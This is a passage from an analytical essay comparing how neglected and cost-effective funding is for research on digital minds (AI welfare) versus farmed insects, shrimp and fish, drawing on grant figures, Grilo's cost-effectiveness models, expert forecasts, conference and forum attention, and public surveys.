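The call may be based on a comparison with AI safety. Ten times Birnbaum's upper figure for digital minds would be 500 people, a little under half of McAleese's count for AI safety. But the call doesn't explain why that would be the right proportion.

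Longview may instead have meant the amount of research that would do the most good. A funder gets the most from a fixed budget when the next dollar does equal good in every field. With logarithmic returns, another dollar in a field at a tenth of its ideal size does ten times as much good as it would elsewhere. On the square-root curve, it does about three times as much. Either would be a strong claim to make in a call that did not compare AI research with other uses of the money.

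Rethink Priorities was clearer about its baseline when it argued for more spending on invertebrates around 2019. It pointed out that invertebrates make up more than 99.9 percent of animals but received less than 1 percent of what effective altruists spent on animals. It did not claim that spending should be proportional to population. Dividing the money strictly that way would give nearly all of it to invertebrates, including worms that may feel nothing.

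Even if Longview is right, donors can't use its claim to choose between AI and insects, because research on insects could be just as far below its ideal size, or further.

### Ranking the fields

Calculating funding per animal requires a count of the animals, and the counts for insects are especially poor. Donovan (2024), in *Is It Time to Care About Insect Welfare?*, reported that farms raise roughly 1.2 trillion insects a year. Birnbaum gave a range from about 50 billion to about 2 trillion. He estimated that around 450 billion shrimp are slaughtered a year, along with 100 to 170 billion fish, which probably includes only farmed fish. He also gave a figure of 90 to 100 billion for farmed land animals killed each year, but labelled them "invertebrate", evidently by mistake.

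The number of farmed animals alive at one time is very different from the number raised in a year. Shrimp are the most numerous at any one time, according to Rethink Priorities' *Strategies for helping farmed shrimp*. In the discussion of Fischer's post, the donor Vasco Grilo estimated that about 38 billion black soldier fly larvae and mealworms were alive on farms. If farms raise 1.2 trillion insects a year, the average insect lives there for about 12 days, though the two figures do not cover exactly the same species.

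The funding figures below are five-year averages of known grants, sorted by animal. "Fish" includes general work on aquatic animals, and some of the insect money also paid for work on shrimp. The figure for shrimp alive at one time assumes farmed shrimp live for four months.

| | Digital minds | Insects | Shrimp, crabs and lobsters | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known funding a year | $0.4–$12.8 million | $0.3 million | $1.0 million | $1.7 million |
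| Full-time staff | Fewer than 50 | 10–15 | – | – |
| Farmed animals killed a year | No agreed count | About 1.2 trillion | About 450 billion | 100–170 billion |
| Funding per billion killed | – | $260 | $2,200 | $10,300–$17,500 |
| Funding per billion alive at one time | – | $8,100 | $6,600 | – |

Insects are the most neglected by total money, by staff and by money per animal killed. But if farms kill only 50 billion insects a year, funding rises to about $6,200 per billion killed, and shrimp become more neglected on that last measure. Shrimp are also the most neglected by money per animal alive at any one time, because they spend months on farms and insects only days. This measure suits donors who care about how long animals spend in bad conditions, while money per animal killed suits those who mainly want to improve slaughter.

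Digital minds could rank anywhere from second place to last place by money, depending mainly on how much Macroscopic spends. At $3 million a year, in line with Birnbaum's guess, the field would have ten times as much as insects. If the two fields were equal in scale and tractability, the next dollar would then be worth ten times as much for insects, a larger advantage than the staff counts suggest. But an extra $300,000 a year for insects would halve that advantage, and an extra $2.7 million would remove it, if insect charities could use that much.

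Money per animal treats every animal as equally important, so it is an imperfect measure of neglect. Grilo estimates that the soil contains 12.8 billion nematodes (tiny worms) for every farmed fly larva or mealworm. By this measure, nematodes are vastly more neglected than anything in the table, although the best-studied species has only 302 neurons. Grilo wants more research on soil animals. Fischer replied that there is too little evidence on most small invertebrates to estimate even a rough probability of sentience, and he preferred to start with well-studied insects. His colleague Mal Graham said that the foundation would run a round of grants on soil invertebrates if donors paid for it.

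### Why nobody can count AI individuals

The same calculation is impossible for digital minds. Scientists can count shrimp even if they disagree about whether shrimp feel anything, but researchers do not agree on what would count as one digital mind. In its call, Longview asked for research on whether an AI system's identity lies in the character it plays, the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the hardware or something else.

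Suppose, using invented figures, that a company runs one model on 10,000 machines, which hold a million conversations at once, and the model plays the same character in all of them. The company could be running one individual, 10,000 or a million. If this were the only model and donors spent $3 million a year on digital minds, they would be spending $3 million, $300 or $3 per individual. Even $3 is more than a million times what donors spend per shrimp killed. For spending per individual to match the shrimp figure, there would have to be about 1.4 trillion AI individuals.

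That doesn't prove that digital minds receive too much money. If no current system is sentient, there are no digital minds today, and donors are paying to prepare for later systems. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2025) suggests that hundreds of millions could exist by 2050, but the estimate is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

### Present and expected neglect

The digital minds field may become less neglected, as it appears to be growing through more than new grants and fellowships. *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes a significant expansion of research training. Longview adds that several mentorship programmes have begun supporting this work and that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have hired people for it. These sources don't give a growth rate, which would require two counts made in the same way at different times.

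Funding for invertebrates has grown too, from at most $300,000 a year around 2019 to an average of about $1.3 million a year since. Most of the increase went to shrimp, crabs and lobsters. It is uncertain whether the growth will continue after Good Ventures' exit. Funding for fish is due to rise with Coefficient Giving's planned grants for slaughter technology.

Future funding matters because others may do the same work later. Cotton-Barratt argued that the value of doing research now is often in having the result sooner, since others would eventually have found it. If thousands of people will be studying AI sentience in ten years, a paper published today may help them reach their conclusions only slightly sooner.

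80,000 Hours considers three reasons why digital minds might not stay neglected. People may care more about the welfare of AI systems once such systems are everywhere, the systems may argue for their own interests, and more advanced AI may help answer the scientific questions. It does not think these reasons settle the matter, because factory farming became common without most people becoming much concerned about the animals, and developers can train a system to deny that it is sentient. Society may also handle the question better if experts have already worked on it for years.

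Insects have fewer obvious future supporters than digital minds. They cannot ask for help, and Birnbaum doubts that their cause will gain the status he expects for digital minds. McAleese's count of people working on AI safety rose from 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. If the digital minds workforce grew at the same rate, it would reach about 140 by early 2029. If the number of people working on insects stayed at 10 to 15, there would then be 9 to 14 people working on digital minds for each person working on insects, up from 3 to 5 today.

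Early funding could matter in both fields. Birnbaum notes that companies and governments may set lasting norms for AI before the subject becomes politically divisive, and he makes a similar point about insect farming, which is still taking shape. Producers can change their killing methods more cheaply before they build large plants, so money for insect welfare may also be worth more now than in ten years, even if nobody else funds it in the meantime.

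## Estimates of what the next dollar would do

Some analysts have tried to estimate the effect of a dollar directly instead of relying on neglectedness. They have the most data for shrimp, because people can count stunners and the animals that pass through them. For digital minds, the nearest thing to data is a survey of experts' forecasts.

### Shrimp stunning

The case for putting animals first is that they exist now, the evidence that they feel is stronger than for any AI system, and donors can check the effects of some ways of helping them. According to *Shrimp Welfare Project*, a 2025 review by the charity recommender Animal Charity Evaluators, each dollar spent on the Shrimp Welfare Project's stunning programme spares about 10,000 shrimp a worse death. The project provides an electrical stunner, free or nearly free, to producers who commit to stunning at least 120 million shrimp a year.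 It has installed eight of the 17 stunners it has agreed to provide, and all 17 should cover about 3.3 billion shrimp a year.

The evaluators converted this into "suffering-adjusted days", each roughly equal to a day of intense pain. Stunning prevents 48 of them per dollar, or about seven minutes of pain per shrimp. The charity also clears sludge from ponds in India for farmers who agree to keep fewer shrimp. That programme reaches about a tenth as many animals per dollar but scored 729, because dirty water affects shrimp for most of their lives, while slaughter takes only minutes. The evaluators trust the sludge programme less despite its higher score, because the studies behind it are few and weak. They gave both scores only moderate weight and could not rule out that stunning sometimes makes a death worse.

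Vasco Grilo, the donor who favours research on soil animals, had already analysed the stunning programme. *Cost-effectiveness of Shrimp Welfare Project's Humane Slaughter Initiative* (Grilo, 2024) estimates that each dollar produces a benefit equivalent to 639 years of healthy human life.

| Input | Grilo's value |
|---|---|
| Shrimp helped per dollar | 15,000 |
| Share that would otherwise suffocate in air | 95% |
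| Excruciating pain while suffocating | 7.6 minutes |
| Badness of excruciating pain, where a very happy life scores 1 for the same length of time | 100,000 |
| A shrimp's capacity for welfare, where a human's is 1 | 0.031 |

On this scale, 7.6 minutes of excruciating pain cancels about 1.4 years of a very happy life. Multiplying by 0.031 gives roughly 0.043 human years per shrimp, or 639 human years for 15,000 shrimp.

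Nearly all of the result comes from scoring excruciating pain at 100,000, which implies that less than a second of it outweighs a day of happiness. Grilo calls his pain scale a guess at the trade-offs he would make for himself. If excruciating pain scored 100 instead, the benefit would fall about 700-fold, to 0.9 years per dollar, which would still be about 90 times his estimate for GiveWell's recommended charities. He also rated stunning 139 times as cost-effective as campaigns to free hens from cages, but that ratio depends on how one compares a few minutes of extreme pain with months of milder pain.

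The two analyses give similar estimates of how many shrimp a dollar reaches. They differ greatly on how much a few minutes of dying matters, a difference that testing stunners cannot resolve.

Both describe average results, but a donor needs to know what more money would do. Aaron Boddy, the charity's chief operations officer, answered this in a comment on Grilo's post. The Navigation Fund's plan to replace Open Philanthropy's money through 2026 covered his charity. Grants already paid for salaries and the work in India, so further donations would buy stunners at $55,000 each. That works out to about 2,200 shrimp per dollar for each year a stunner is used, compared with a past average of 1,500.

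Shrimp Welfare Project can place only so many stunners at that price. Animal Charity Evaluators thought the charity could use $3.6 million a year well in 2026 and 2027, only $750,000 more than it expected to raise in 2025. The charity has written that it has no funding gap, though it believes large sums could increase the number of shrimp it reaches from about 4.5 billion a year to more than 100 billion as soon as 2030. Unless that larger plan works, the best-documented opportunity could be fully funded with less than $1 million a year in new money.

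### Grilo's comparison of soil animals and AI

Grilo (2025), in *Increasing the welfare of soil animals will remain much more cost-effective than...*, compared animals and AI systems in a single calculation. He concluded that helping soil animals would remain more cost-effective than helping digital minds for at least the next few decades.

For AI, Grilo imagined a donor paying for the computing that a happy digital mind needs. He assumed that a human brain performs 10^15 operations a second, or about 3.2 × 10^22 a year. With one unit of welfare defined as a year of healthy human life, each operation in a human brain produces about 3.2 × 10^-23 units. He assumed that AI systems get the same welfare from each operation, which he thought was generous to AI. The best-value hardware in November 2023 performed 4.2 × 10^18 operations per dollar. On these assumptions, a dollar bought 0.000133 units,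 and the equivalent of a year of healthy human life cost about $7,500.

For soil animals, Grilo chose a Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research fund that reduces human deaths. Farmers use more land to feed the people who survive. Grilo thought that farmland holds fewer soil animals than the land it replaces, and he calculated that each dollar prevents about 5 billion years of life among ants, termites, springtails, mites and nematodes. He guessed that these lives are bad on average, which would make having fewer of them an improvement.

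To compare a worm's welfare with a person's, Grilo estimated each animal's capacity for welfare as the square root of the ratio of its neuron count to a human's. A nematode with 302 neurons gets about 1/17,000 of the human value. The total came to roughly 70,000 units per dollar, or 530 million times the figure for AI. The computing power a dollar buys would have to double 29 times to close the gap, which would take 61 years at the recent pace. He expected it to take longer, because current chip technology may reach its physical limits after 6 to 10 more doublings.

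The ratio of 530 million is the product of two smaller ones. Even if soil animals counted for nothing, the fund would do about 1,100 times as much good as paying for computing, because of the human lives it saves. Counting soil animals multiplies that ratio by about 480,000.

The figure of 1,100 rests on the unrealistic assumption that donors to digital minds buy computing for happy AI systems. Companies pay for the computing, and donors try to change how companies treat the systems that run on it. Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on systems with as much welfare per dollar as Grilo assumed, and a $1 million grant improves that welfare by 1 percent for one year. The grant would produce 0.13 units per dollar, which is a thousand times Grilo's figure for AI and almost as much as the fund's benefit to humans.

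The 480,000 depends on Grilo's guess about the quality of soil animals' lives. He set their average welfare at minus 25 percent of a fully happy animal's. An average of zero would erase the benefit, and plus 25 percent would turn it into an equally large harm. The square-root rule affects the size of the fund's lead over AI but not the ranking. The fund still came out ahead when Grilo tried rules that gave small animals far less weight, although under the rules that gave them the least, it led only because of the humans it saved.

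In December 2025 Grilo wrote that he was very uncertain whether soil animals have good or bad lives and whether farmland reduces their numbers. He argued that he needed only an average for the calculation, however wide the uncertainty around it. In his example, a soil animal's life could plausibly be anywhere from 5.25 times as bad as a happy life is good to 4.75 times as good as a happy life. If the values follow a normal distribution with that range, the chance that soil animals' lives are bad is only about 53 percent. (Grilo gave 50.9 percent, but he overstated the spread.) The huge advantage for soil animals therefore depends on odds only slightly better than even. Grilo now recommends research on soil animals over changes in land use, and his calculation supports that recommendation much better than it supports the fund.

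Lucius Caviola, who studies how people think about digital minds, objected that digital minds might produce welfare far more efficiently than humans, and that norms established now might prevent large-scale suffering decades later. Grilo replied that he knew no principled way to estimate that efficiency. He was also pessimistic about influencing a world 29 doublings away, which he compared to trying 61 years ago to improve the welfare of today's AI systems.

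His answer on norms is weak because the 61 years are the time until buying digital welfare becomes as cheap as his way of helping soil animals, and large numbers of digital minds could exist much sooner. Donors would then need to influence events 15 or 25 years ahead, which is hard but much less hopeless than influencing events 61 years ahead.

### Why the Arthropoda Foundation starts with farmed insects

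Bob Fischer and Mal Graham make most of the Arthropoda Foundation's decisions, and both have explained to Grilo why soil animals are not a priority. Graham wrote that nematodes and some other soil invertebrates seemed too unlikely to be sentient, and that nobody knew enough about how to help those that might be. She and Fischer wanted grants that look good under many assumptions, and they distrusted methods that need a precise probability. Donors had also informally restricted much of the foundation's money to farmed insects and shrimp.

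Fischer prefers well-studied insects because findings about their behaviour, physiology and anatomy point in the same direction. Researchers in one experiment gave fruit flies the human receptor for capsaicin, the chemical that makes chillies hot, and the flies starved to death rather than eat food containing it. In another, flies burned with a probe became sensitive to temperatures that had not bothered them before. Fischer calls such findings suggestive but not decisive. He adds that research on farmed insects produces the welfare measures and trained scientists that anyone studying smaller animals will need.

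Grilo responded that Fischer had already accepted a bigger leap, from chickens, with about 221 million neurons, to black soldier fly larvae, with about 11,000. Springtails may have 3,800, and Grilo saw no reason for the chance of sentience to fall sharply over that smaller step. Ants support his argument better because they have about 250,000 neurons, more than the larvae. Grilo (2025), in *Prioritise soil animals over farmed invertebrates?*, calculated that soil ants and termites outnumber farmed fly larvae and mealworms by 3.9 million to one.

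The example of ants at least partly addresses Fischer's worry about evidence, but not Graham's. A farm can change how it kills larvae, but nobody has a comparable improvement to offer wild ants.

Grilo also doubts that any farm reform is safe to support without knowing its effect on soil animals. In a comment on Shrimp Welfare Project's plans for growth, he estimated that the effect on soil animals would exceed the gain to shrimp if stunning led people to replace even 0.04 percent of the shrimp with farmed fish. A donor who shared his doubt could fund almost no work on farmed animals until someone found out whether springtails have good lives. Grilo did not draw that conclusion, but he ranked Arthropoda first in the EA Forum's donation vote because it builds capacity for such research.

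### Forecasts for digital minds

The argument for putting digital minds first is mostly about the future. Mogensen, Saad and Butlin observe that digital minds could multiply fast enough to outnumber humans within a fairly short time. They also cite the idea that a mind running on fast circuits could experience many lifetimes in a few hours.

In February and March 2025, Caviola and Saad asked 67 people for forecasts for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). The participants were 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, and 4 people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad defined a digital mind as any computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to consider only those with at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare.

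| By the year | Median chance that someone has created a digital mind |
|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.5% |
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Most participants had some connection to effective altruism, LessWrong or AI safety, communities that tend to take the subject seriously. Caviola and Saad warn that this may have raised the forecasts. The median answer for 2040 was about 50 percent among researchers on digital minds and among AI specialists, 35 percent among the academics, and 15 percent among the seven forecasters, who are too few to rely on. A separate survey of 582 AI researchers, which Caviola also worked on, found a median of 25 percent by 2034. Selection within the smaller group therefore probably doesn't fully explain its forecasts, though knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on consciousness.

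Participants also estimated how long it would take, once the first digital mind existed, for all digital minds together to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans.

| Humans matched | Median | Average, leaving out those who answered "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 year | 13 years |
| 1 million | 2 years | 33 years |
| 1 billion | 5 years | 89 years |
| 1 trillion | 10 years | 498 years |

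A minority expected much slower growth, which is why the averages are much higher than the medians. All of these answers assume that the first digital mind is a machine learning system created by 2040, which participants gave a median chance of at most 40 percent. Birnbaum leaves out this assumption when he presents the trillion-human forecast alongside the 50 percent chance by 2050. The assumption matters because, as the survey recorded, digital minds created that early would presumably be easy to make and so would spread quickly.

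Welfare capacity is also different from suffering. Participants disagreed about whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, but leaned slightly towards good. The value of a grant is only the improvement it causes, which may be a small part of a very large total.

### Early action on AI and on insect farms

Donors who want to act before an industry's practices are established could also fund work on farmed insects. In *Forecasting farmed animal numbers in 2033*, written for Rethink Priorities, McKay and Shah (2025) estimated that people could slaughter almost 6 trillion farmed animals in 2033, about four times as many as in 2023. Invertebrates would make up 95 percent of them. Birnbaum cites a Rethink Priorities range of 1.8 to 17.3 trillion for farmed insects alone.

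These forecasts could be too high. Rethink Priorities' *Investments into insect farming* describes several well-funded companies that failed. The South African fly producer Agriprotein entered administration in 2021, the American mealworm company Beta Hatch closed in late 2023, and the French producer Ynsect sought court protection in late 2024. But insect farming needs only money and customers to grow, whereas the forecasts for AI depend on machines becoming conscious. The insect industry is also concentrated, with seven companies accounting for 78 percent of publicly disclosed investment, so an advocate could reach most of it with a few meetings.

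Factory farming is the usual example in arguments for early action. Birnbaum credits the philosopher Andreas Mogensen with suggesting that it may persist largely because it became established before people thought seriously about its ethics. If someone proposed it today, the public would probably reject it. Birnbaum adds that animals would likely have fared better if more people had paid attention at the beginning.

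Nobody can test that claim, and factory farming also spread because it made meat cheap. Birnbaum himself suspects that moral concern often collapses once it becomes expensive. Early norms seem most likely to last where they cost little. A rule against running a profitable AI system because it may be suffering would be expensive, but it might cost a company little to design a faster killing method into a new insect plant or to let an AI model end an abusive conversation.

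### Waiting for better AI

Some people think donors should leave much of this work for later. If AI systems soon become better than humans at research, they could study consciousness faster and with better tools. A theoretical discovery that costs a donor $1 million today might cost almost nothing in 2035. Most participants in the survey also thought digital minds were unlikely to arrive before artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do almost all economically valuable work at least as well as humans. Caviola and Saad concluded that donors may have reason to prefer projects whose main effects come after that point.

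Birnbaum replies that digital minds may arrive before AI can answer the questions about them. Even if an AI system answered them, people would need a way to judge whether to trust the answers, and that might require having done much of the research themselves. Birnbaum adds that if AI companies will have settled their practices before there is a scientific answer, work on norms and on placing thoughtful people in those companies has to happen sooner.

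These replies justify some grants better than others. A general theory of consciousness is the easiest to postpone, since its value depends little on who finds it or when, as long as it arrives in time. Advice to a company that is writing its policies this year is the hardest to postpone. Waiting also affects animals differently, because an AI system in 2035 may be able to determine whether shrimp feel pain but can't help the shrimp that suffocate before then.

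### Birnbaum's doubts about leverage

Birnbaum attended the Eleos conference expecting to find that digital minds were among the most important causes. He left thinking the stakes could be enormous but that "our current levers may be weaker" than he had believed. Without a reliable test for consciousness, researchers have little idea what would be good or bad for an AI system. Lessons from today's models may not apply to later ones. Public opinion could change completely once AI starts taking people's jobs. Company incentives may also matter more than anything researchers write.

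He is less pessimistic about changing those incentives, if anyone can find a way. He also notes that work on digital minds may have an advantage over work on animals, because developers may be able to design the states that matter morally. If researchers knew what made an AI system's experience good, a company might be able to build it in, whereas a shrimp charity cannot redesign shrimp. This advantage is still theoretical. Birnbaum thinks that animal charities in general can be more confident of having some effect. He is less sure about insect projects because it is too early to tell which of them work, if any do.

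### A worked comparison

Birnbaum expects a full numerical comparison to be uninformative at this stage, but a rough one can still show which disagreements matter. The table compares three uses of $1 million. The number of shrimp comes from Animal Charity Evaluators, and the welfare at stake for each shrimp combines the seven minutes of pain with Grilo's figure of 0.031. The other inputs are illustrative.

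| | Shrimp stunners | Slaughter standards for insect farms | Welfare practices at AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the beings are sentient | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| Number affected | 10 billion | 50 trillion over ten years | 1 billion |
| Welfare at stake for each, in human terms | 0.2 minutes | 0.01 minutes | 0.1 years |
| Chance that the grant changes the outcome | 80% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
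| Expected benefit, in human years | 1,200 | 190 | 200 |

Multiplying down each column gives the last row. The shrimp figure is about six times the AI figure. It would still be larger if everyone became certain that the AI systems were sentient, because the AI figure would then rise only to 1,000.

A different estimate of the chance that a grant changes the outcome can easily reverse the ranking. If the AI grant's chance is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 100,000, it is worth 2,000 years and comes first. It equals the shrimp grant at about 1 in 16,000, while the insect grant would need a chance of about 1 in 160. A donor can visit a farm to see whether it uses its stunner, but there is no track record for judging whether a grant for AI welfare has a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of changing company practice. Most of the research that both fields fund is about sentience, although in this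 example uncertainty about sentience matters less than uncertainty about whether the grant will work.

The number of digital minds could also reverse the ranking. If there were a trillion rather than a billion, the AI column would rise from 200 to 200,000 years. However, Birnbaum points out that more people will try to influence the outcome as the stakes become clearer. If a thousandfold increase in the population made one early grant a thousandth as likely to matter, the column would stay at 200 years.

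The shrimp column is just as sensitive to how one weighs pain. Grilo's pain scale would raise the estimate from 1,200 years to more than 100 million. A donor who used that scale would also have to apply it to any AI system capable of equally intense suffering, so the scale doesn't automatically favour shrimp.

### What a mixed portfolio gains

Suppose a funder with $10 million thinks 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 are equally likely to be the right figure for AI. The expected benefit of the AI grant is then the average of 2,000 and 200, or 1,100 years per million dollars, which is close to the 1,200 for shrimp.

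If every million did as much good as the first, giving everything to shrimp welfare would be best. An even split would reduce the expected benefit by only 5 percent, a small loss for a donor who dislikes relying on one set of guesses.

Returns usually diminish, though, which makes splitting the money more effective. If benefits grow with the square root of spending, $10 million for shrimp alone yields about 3,800 years, while $5 million for each field yields about 5,200, or about a third more. Diminishing returns are realistic here because Animal Charity Evaluators thought the main shrimp charity could use only $3.6 million a year in total.

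On these inputs, splitting the money raises the expected total but not the chance of success. The AI half has a more than 99.9 percent chance of changing nothing, so the funder gives up some fairly dependable help for shrimp in return for a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. Someone who shares Fischer's preference for robust grants could reasonably refuse that trade.

Rethink Priorities uses a model it built for choosing between causes to guide its own Cross-Cause Fund. Because many donors give through funds, the model rates whole funds by the marginal cost-effectiveness of the work they support. Any such rating for digital minds will need an estimate of how often grants change what companies do. Funders could start collecting evidence for that estimate now, for example by recording which recommendations AI companies adopt and whether the companies stick with them when doing so becomes costly.

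## Signs of attention beyond money

A cause can attract newspaper articles, conferences and job applicants before it attracts much money, and donors may discover new fields that way. AI welfare almost certainly gets more of this attention than shrimp or insect welfare does. Whether it gets more than its fair share depends on the criterion for dividing attention among causes.

### Disproportionate to what

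Attention could be out of proportion to the number of beings, the evidence that they can feel, the money available to help them, or what may be at stake later.

According to Will and colleagues, the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman argue that if AI systems can fare well or badly, current practices may cause up to a billion AI deaths a day. This rough figure comes to about 365 billion a year, compared with the 450 billion shrimp that people slaughter and the 1.2 trillion insects that farms raise. By number alone, AI systems would then deserve nearly as much attention as shrimp. But they presumably count something like each conversation as an individual. If the individual is the model, there are far too few AI systems to justify the coverage by number alone.

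AI welfare looks most overexposed when its share of attention is compared with the evidence for sentience. Experts put the chance that some AI system is already conscious at around 4.5 percent on average, which Patrick Butlin of Eleos thinks is about right. Rethink Priorities' Digital Consciousness Model gives about 8 percent for systems from 2024. If shrimp have a 40 percent chance of being sentient, as the earlier grant comparison assumed for illustration, they would get five to nine times as much attention as AI if attention were proportional to these probabilities. Jeff Sebo of the NYU center told Vox that ants are more likely to be sentient than the current ChatGPT.

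If digital minds receive only a few million dollars a year, as Birnbaum guessed, the field's funding is probably much smaller than its prominence would suggest. That is a reason to expect its funding to grow, but it doesn't show that animals are losing money.

Future stakes can justify almost any amount of attention. Someone who accepts the rapid growth in digital minds forecast by Caviola and Saad's survey could think the subject still gets too little coverage. They should probably also want more coverage of insect farms, where the animals already exist and their numbers may grow quickly.

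### Press, research and meetings

Nobody appears to have counted articles on AI sentience and invertebrate sentience over the same years, so any comparison of press coverage is based on impressions. The Digital Minds Newsletter reported that public discussion of AI consciousness increased during 2025. By June 2026, a papal encyclical had stated that AI systems do not feel joy or pain, and the biologist Richard Dawkins had declared Claude conscious after talking to it for three days.

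The newsletter's June 2026 issue lists 21 items under press and public discourse. The five on AI that merely seems conscious are all about dangers to people, such as delusions and manipulation. The case for giving AI systems moral consideration is clearest in pieces from Popular Mechanics, TIME and Vox. Sebo makes it in all three, and each time he brings in animals: factory farming, past debates over animal minds, and ants.

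Other signs of attention are easier to count, though few of them match exactly.

| Sign of attention | Digital minds | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Conferences in 2025 | About 150 people at Eleos's conference | Over 300 at the largest AI For Animals conference |
| EA Forum debate weeks | 558 voters on AI welfare, July 2024 | 564 voters on animal welfare against global health |
| Anthropic's documents | 22 of 123 pages for Claude 4; 8 pages for Claude Opus 4.6 | One line in Claude's constitution, by critics' count |
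| Research | More than 60 entries in one newsletter issue, June 2026 | Seven insect studies funded by Arthropoda, 2025 |

The research row exaggerates the gap. The newsletter's list is broad and includes studies of human brains and essays arguing that AI cannot be conscious. Many of the researchers on it work at universities or AI companies and probably needed no grant from a digital minds funder. The seven insect studies are only those that one small foundation funded, and other scientists publish on insect welfare without its help. Still, many philosophers and computer scientists already want to write about AI, and insect research has no equally large group to draw on.

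AI For Animals, now called Sentient Futures, works mainly on how AI will affect animals. Its largest meeting in 2025 was twice the size of Eleos's, so interest in AI does not always mean interest in AI's own welfare. NYU's summit in April 2026 had around 80 participants and covered nonhumans in general. Attendance figures for meetings on shrimp or insects alone are hard to find.

Digital minds probably has its largest lead over animal sentience in training. In March 2026, Will, Lucius and Bradford reported that three training programmes, Future Impact Group, MATS and SPAR, were offering fellowships or mentoring on digital sentience. They also reported two new organisations: Reciprocal Research, which does experiments on AI consciousness, and Cambridge Digital Minds, which studies what digital minds would mean for society. By May, the Cambridge group was teaching its first online course. There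 are fewer such routes into insect welfare work, and the known grants mostly support students and researchers in university laboratories.

Zach Freitas-Groff counted pages on potential moral patienthood in Anthropic's Claude 4 document and found that they made up 18 percent of it. The welfare assessment for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, takes up less than 5 percent of that model's document (pages 158 to 165). Freitas-Groff's figure may include more than the formal assessment, and the drop doesn't mean Anthropic has lost interest. Opus 4.6 took part in interviews before its release, and Anthropic gave a retired model, Claude Opus 3, a weekly newsletter because the model had expressed a preference for one.

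Some people have complained that Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of the model's values, has only one line on animal welfare. A contributor to *AI and animal welfare* found the complaint arbitrary because the line's content matters more than its length, and added that the line reflects how people in general treat animals. A company also has an obvious reason to write more about its own product than about animals, so the space given to each is weak evidence of how Anthropic would rank the two.

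### The Forum's debate week

The EA Forum held AI Welfare Debate Week from 1 to 7 July 2024, a few weeks after Good Ventures announced its exit. Users moved an icon along a slider to show how far they agreed that "AI welfare should be an EA priority". The organiser, Toby Tremlett, defined a priority in *Announcing AI Welfare Debate Week* as a cause that should get 5 percent of effective altruism's talent and 5 percent of its funding, counting only people and money free to go to any cause.

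In *AI Welfare Debate Week retrospective*, Tremlett (2024) counted 28 posts and 558 voters, though he had hoped for only 50 participants. He found that 53 people had moved their icon by at least a quarter of the slider. He published the votes as a chart without an average and described them as "quite nicely distributed". The Forum's users evidently disagreed, but the vote does not show how much support AI welfare had.

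Even an average would have been hard to interpret. A user named Leo pointed out that someone who wanted to give AI welfare 3 percent and strongly opposed giving it 5 should logically put the icon at the far "disagree" end, next to people who wanted to give it nothing. Toby suggested treating a half agreement as support for some figure below 5 percent, but Leo replied that others might read it as qualified support for the full 5.

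Participants also disagreed about how much money and how many people were at issue.

| Basis for the 5 percent | Size |
|---|---|
| Money free to go to any cause, one commenter's reading | About $10 million by the end of 2025 |
| All effective altruist funding in 2023, another participant's reading | About $49 million a year |
| Everyone who has taken a well-known giving pledge | About 449 people |
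| People who work directly on effective altruist causes | About 67 to 114 people |

If the share that people were voting on is read as $10 million, the high estimate of $12.8 million a year for digital minds would exceed it. If the share is read as $49 million, the estimate would be about a quarter of it. Birnbaum's count of "fewer than 50" people is lower than every staffing figure, but fairly close to the lowest.

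The event also provides some evidence on whether AI welfare takes attention from other subjects. Users spent 127 hours on its posts that week, or 11.6 percent of all their time on the Forum. Total time on the site did not rise noticeably during the debate, so readers probably took much of the 127 hours from other posts, though the figures do not show whether those posts were about animals. The effect faded quickly, with the share falling to about 4 percent the following week, based on Tremlett's totals.

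Animals have had debate weeks of their own. In one, 564 people voted on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. The average was 0.70 on a scale where 1 meant full agreement. Turnout was nearly the same as for AI welfare, so Forum users were no less interested in animals. The proposition covered all animals, though, so the result does not distinguish support for hens from support for shrimp.

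By March 2026 the Forum was discussing AI and animals together. EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) asked whether artificial general intelligence that goes well for humans will also go well for animals. In the discussion thread, *AGI & Animals* (2026), Steven Rouk saw a slight majority for "disagree" and a great deal of uncertainty. The week's discussion covered chickens and wild animals, but the welfare of AI systems was not part of the question.

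### What the public worries about

Surveys suggest that coverage has not made the public worry much about the welfare of AI systems. The most direct question comes from Travis M.'s *What's scaring people about AI?*, a study of 16 concerns that included "AI itself experiencing suffering when we train or run it". Clearer Thinking, which published the study, recruited 403 people through an online platform in October 2025.

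Concern about AI suffering came last by a wide margin. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control ranked highest, and 12 other concerns clustered below them. Spirituality and religiosity were the only demographic traits associated with greater concern about AI suffering. The question is about training and running AI now, so it may miss people who worry about later systems. It also can't distinguish people who think AI can't suffer from people who think it might but don't care.

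Believing that AI systems are conscious does not always go together with caring about them. Hamid Moradi and collaborators found that around half of 553 academics attributed some degree of consciousness to current language models, as Will and colleagues reported. Respondents' general beliefs predicted their answers much better than their technical knowledge did. In five other studies, Ali Ladak and collaborators measured "substratism", the tendency to value AI systems less because they are not biological. People who scored higher were more likely to put humans before AI in moral dilemmas and in decisions about charity.

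None of these studies asked about shrimp or insects, so they cannot show whether the public would rather help animals than AI systems. Sentience Institute runs a survey with three questions on concern for the treatment of language models and six on the treatment of AI systems more broadly. If the institute added matching questions about invertebrates and repeated them, readers could see whether concern for one group rises as concern for the other falls.

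A survey of 272 specialists on the risks of AI also left AI welfare out of its main rankings. Alexander Saeri and collaborators had asked about the mistreatment of systems that might be sentient, but they excluded that item because their definition of harm covered only humans. They warned that its low ratings reflected this definition, not a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

### The argument that AI crowds out animals

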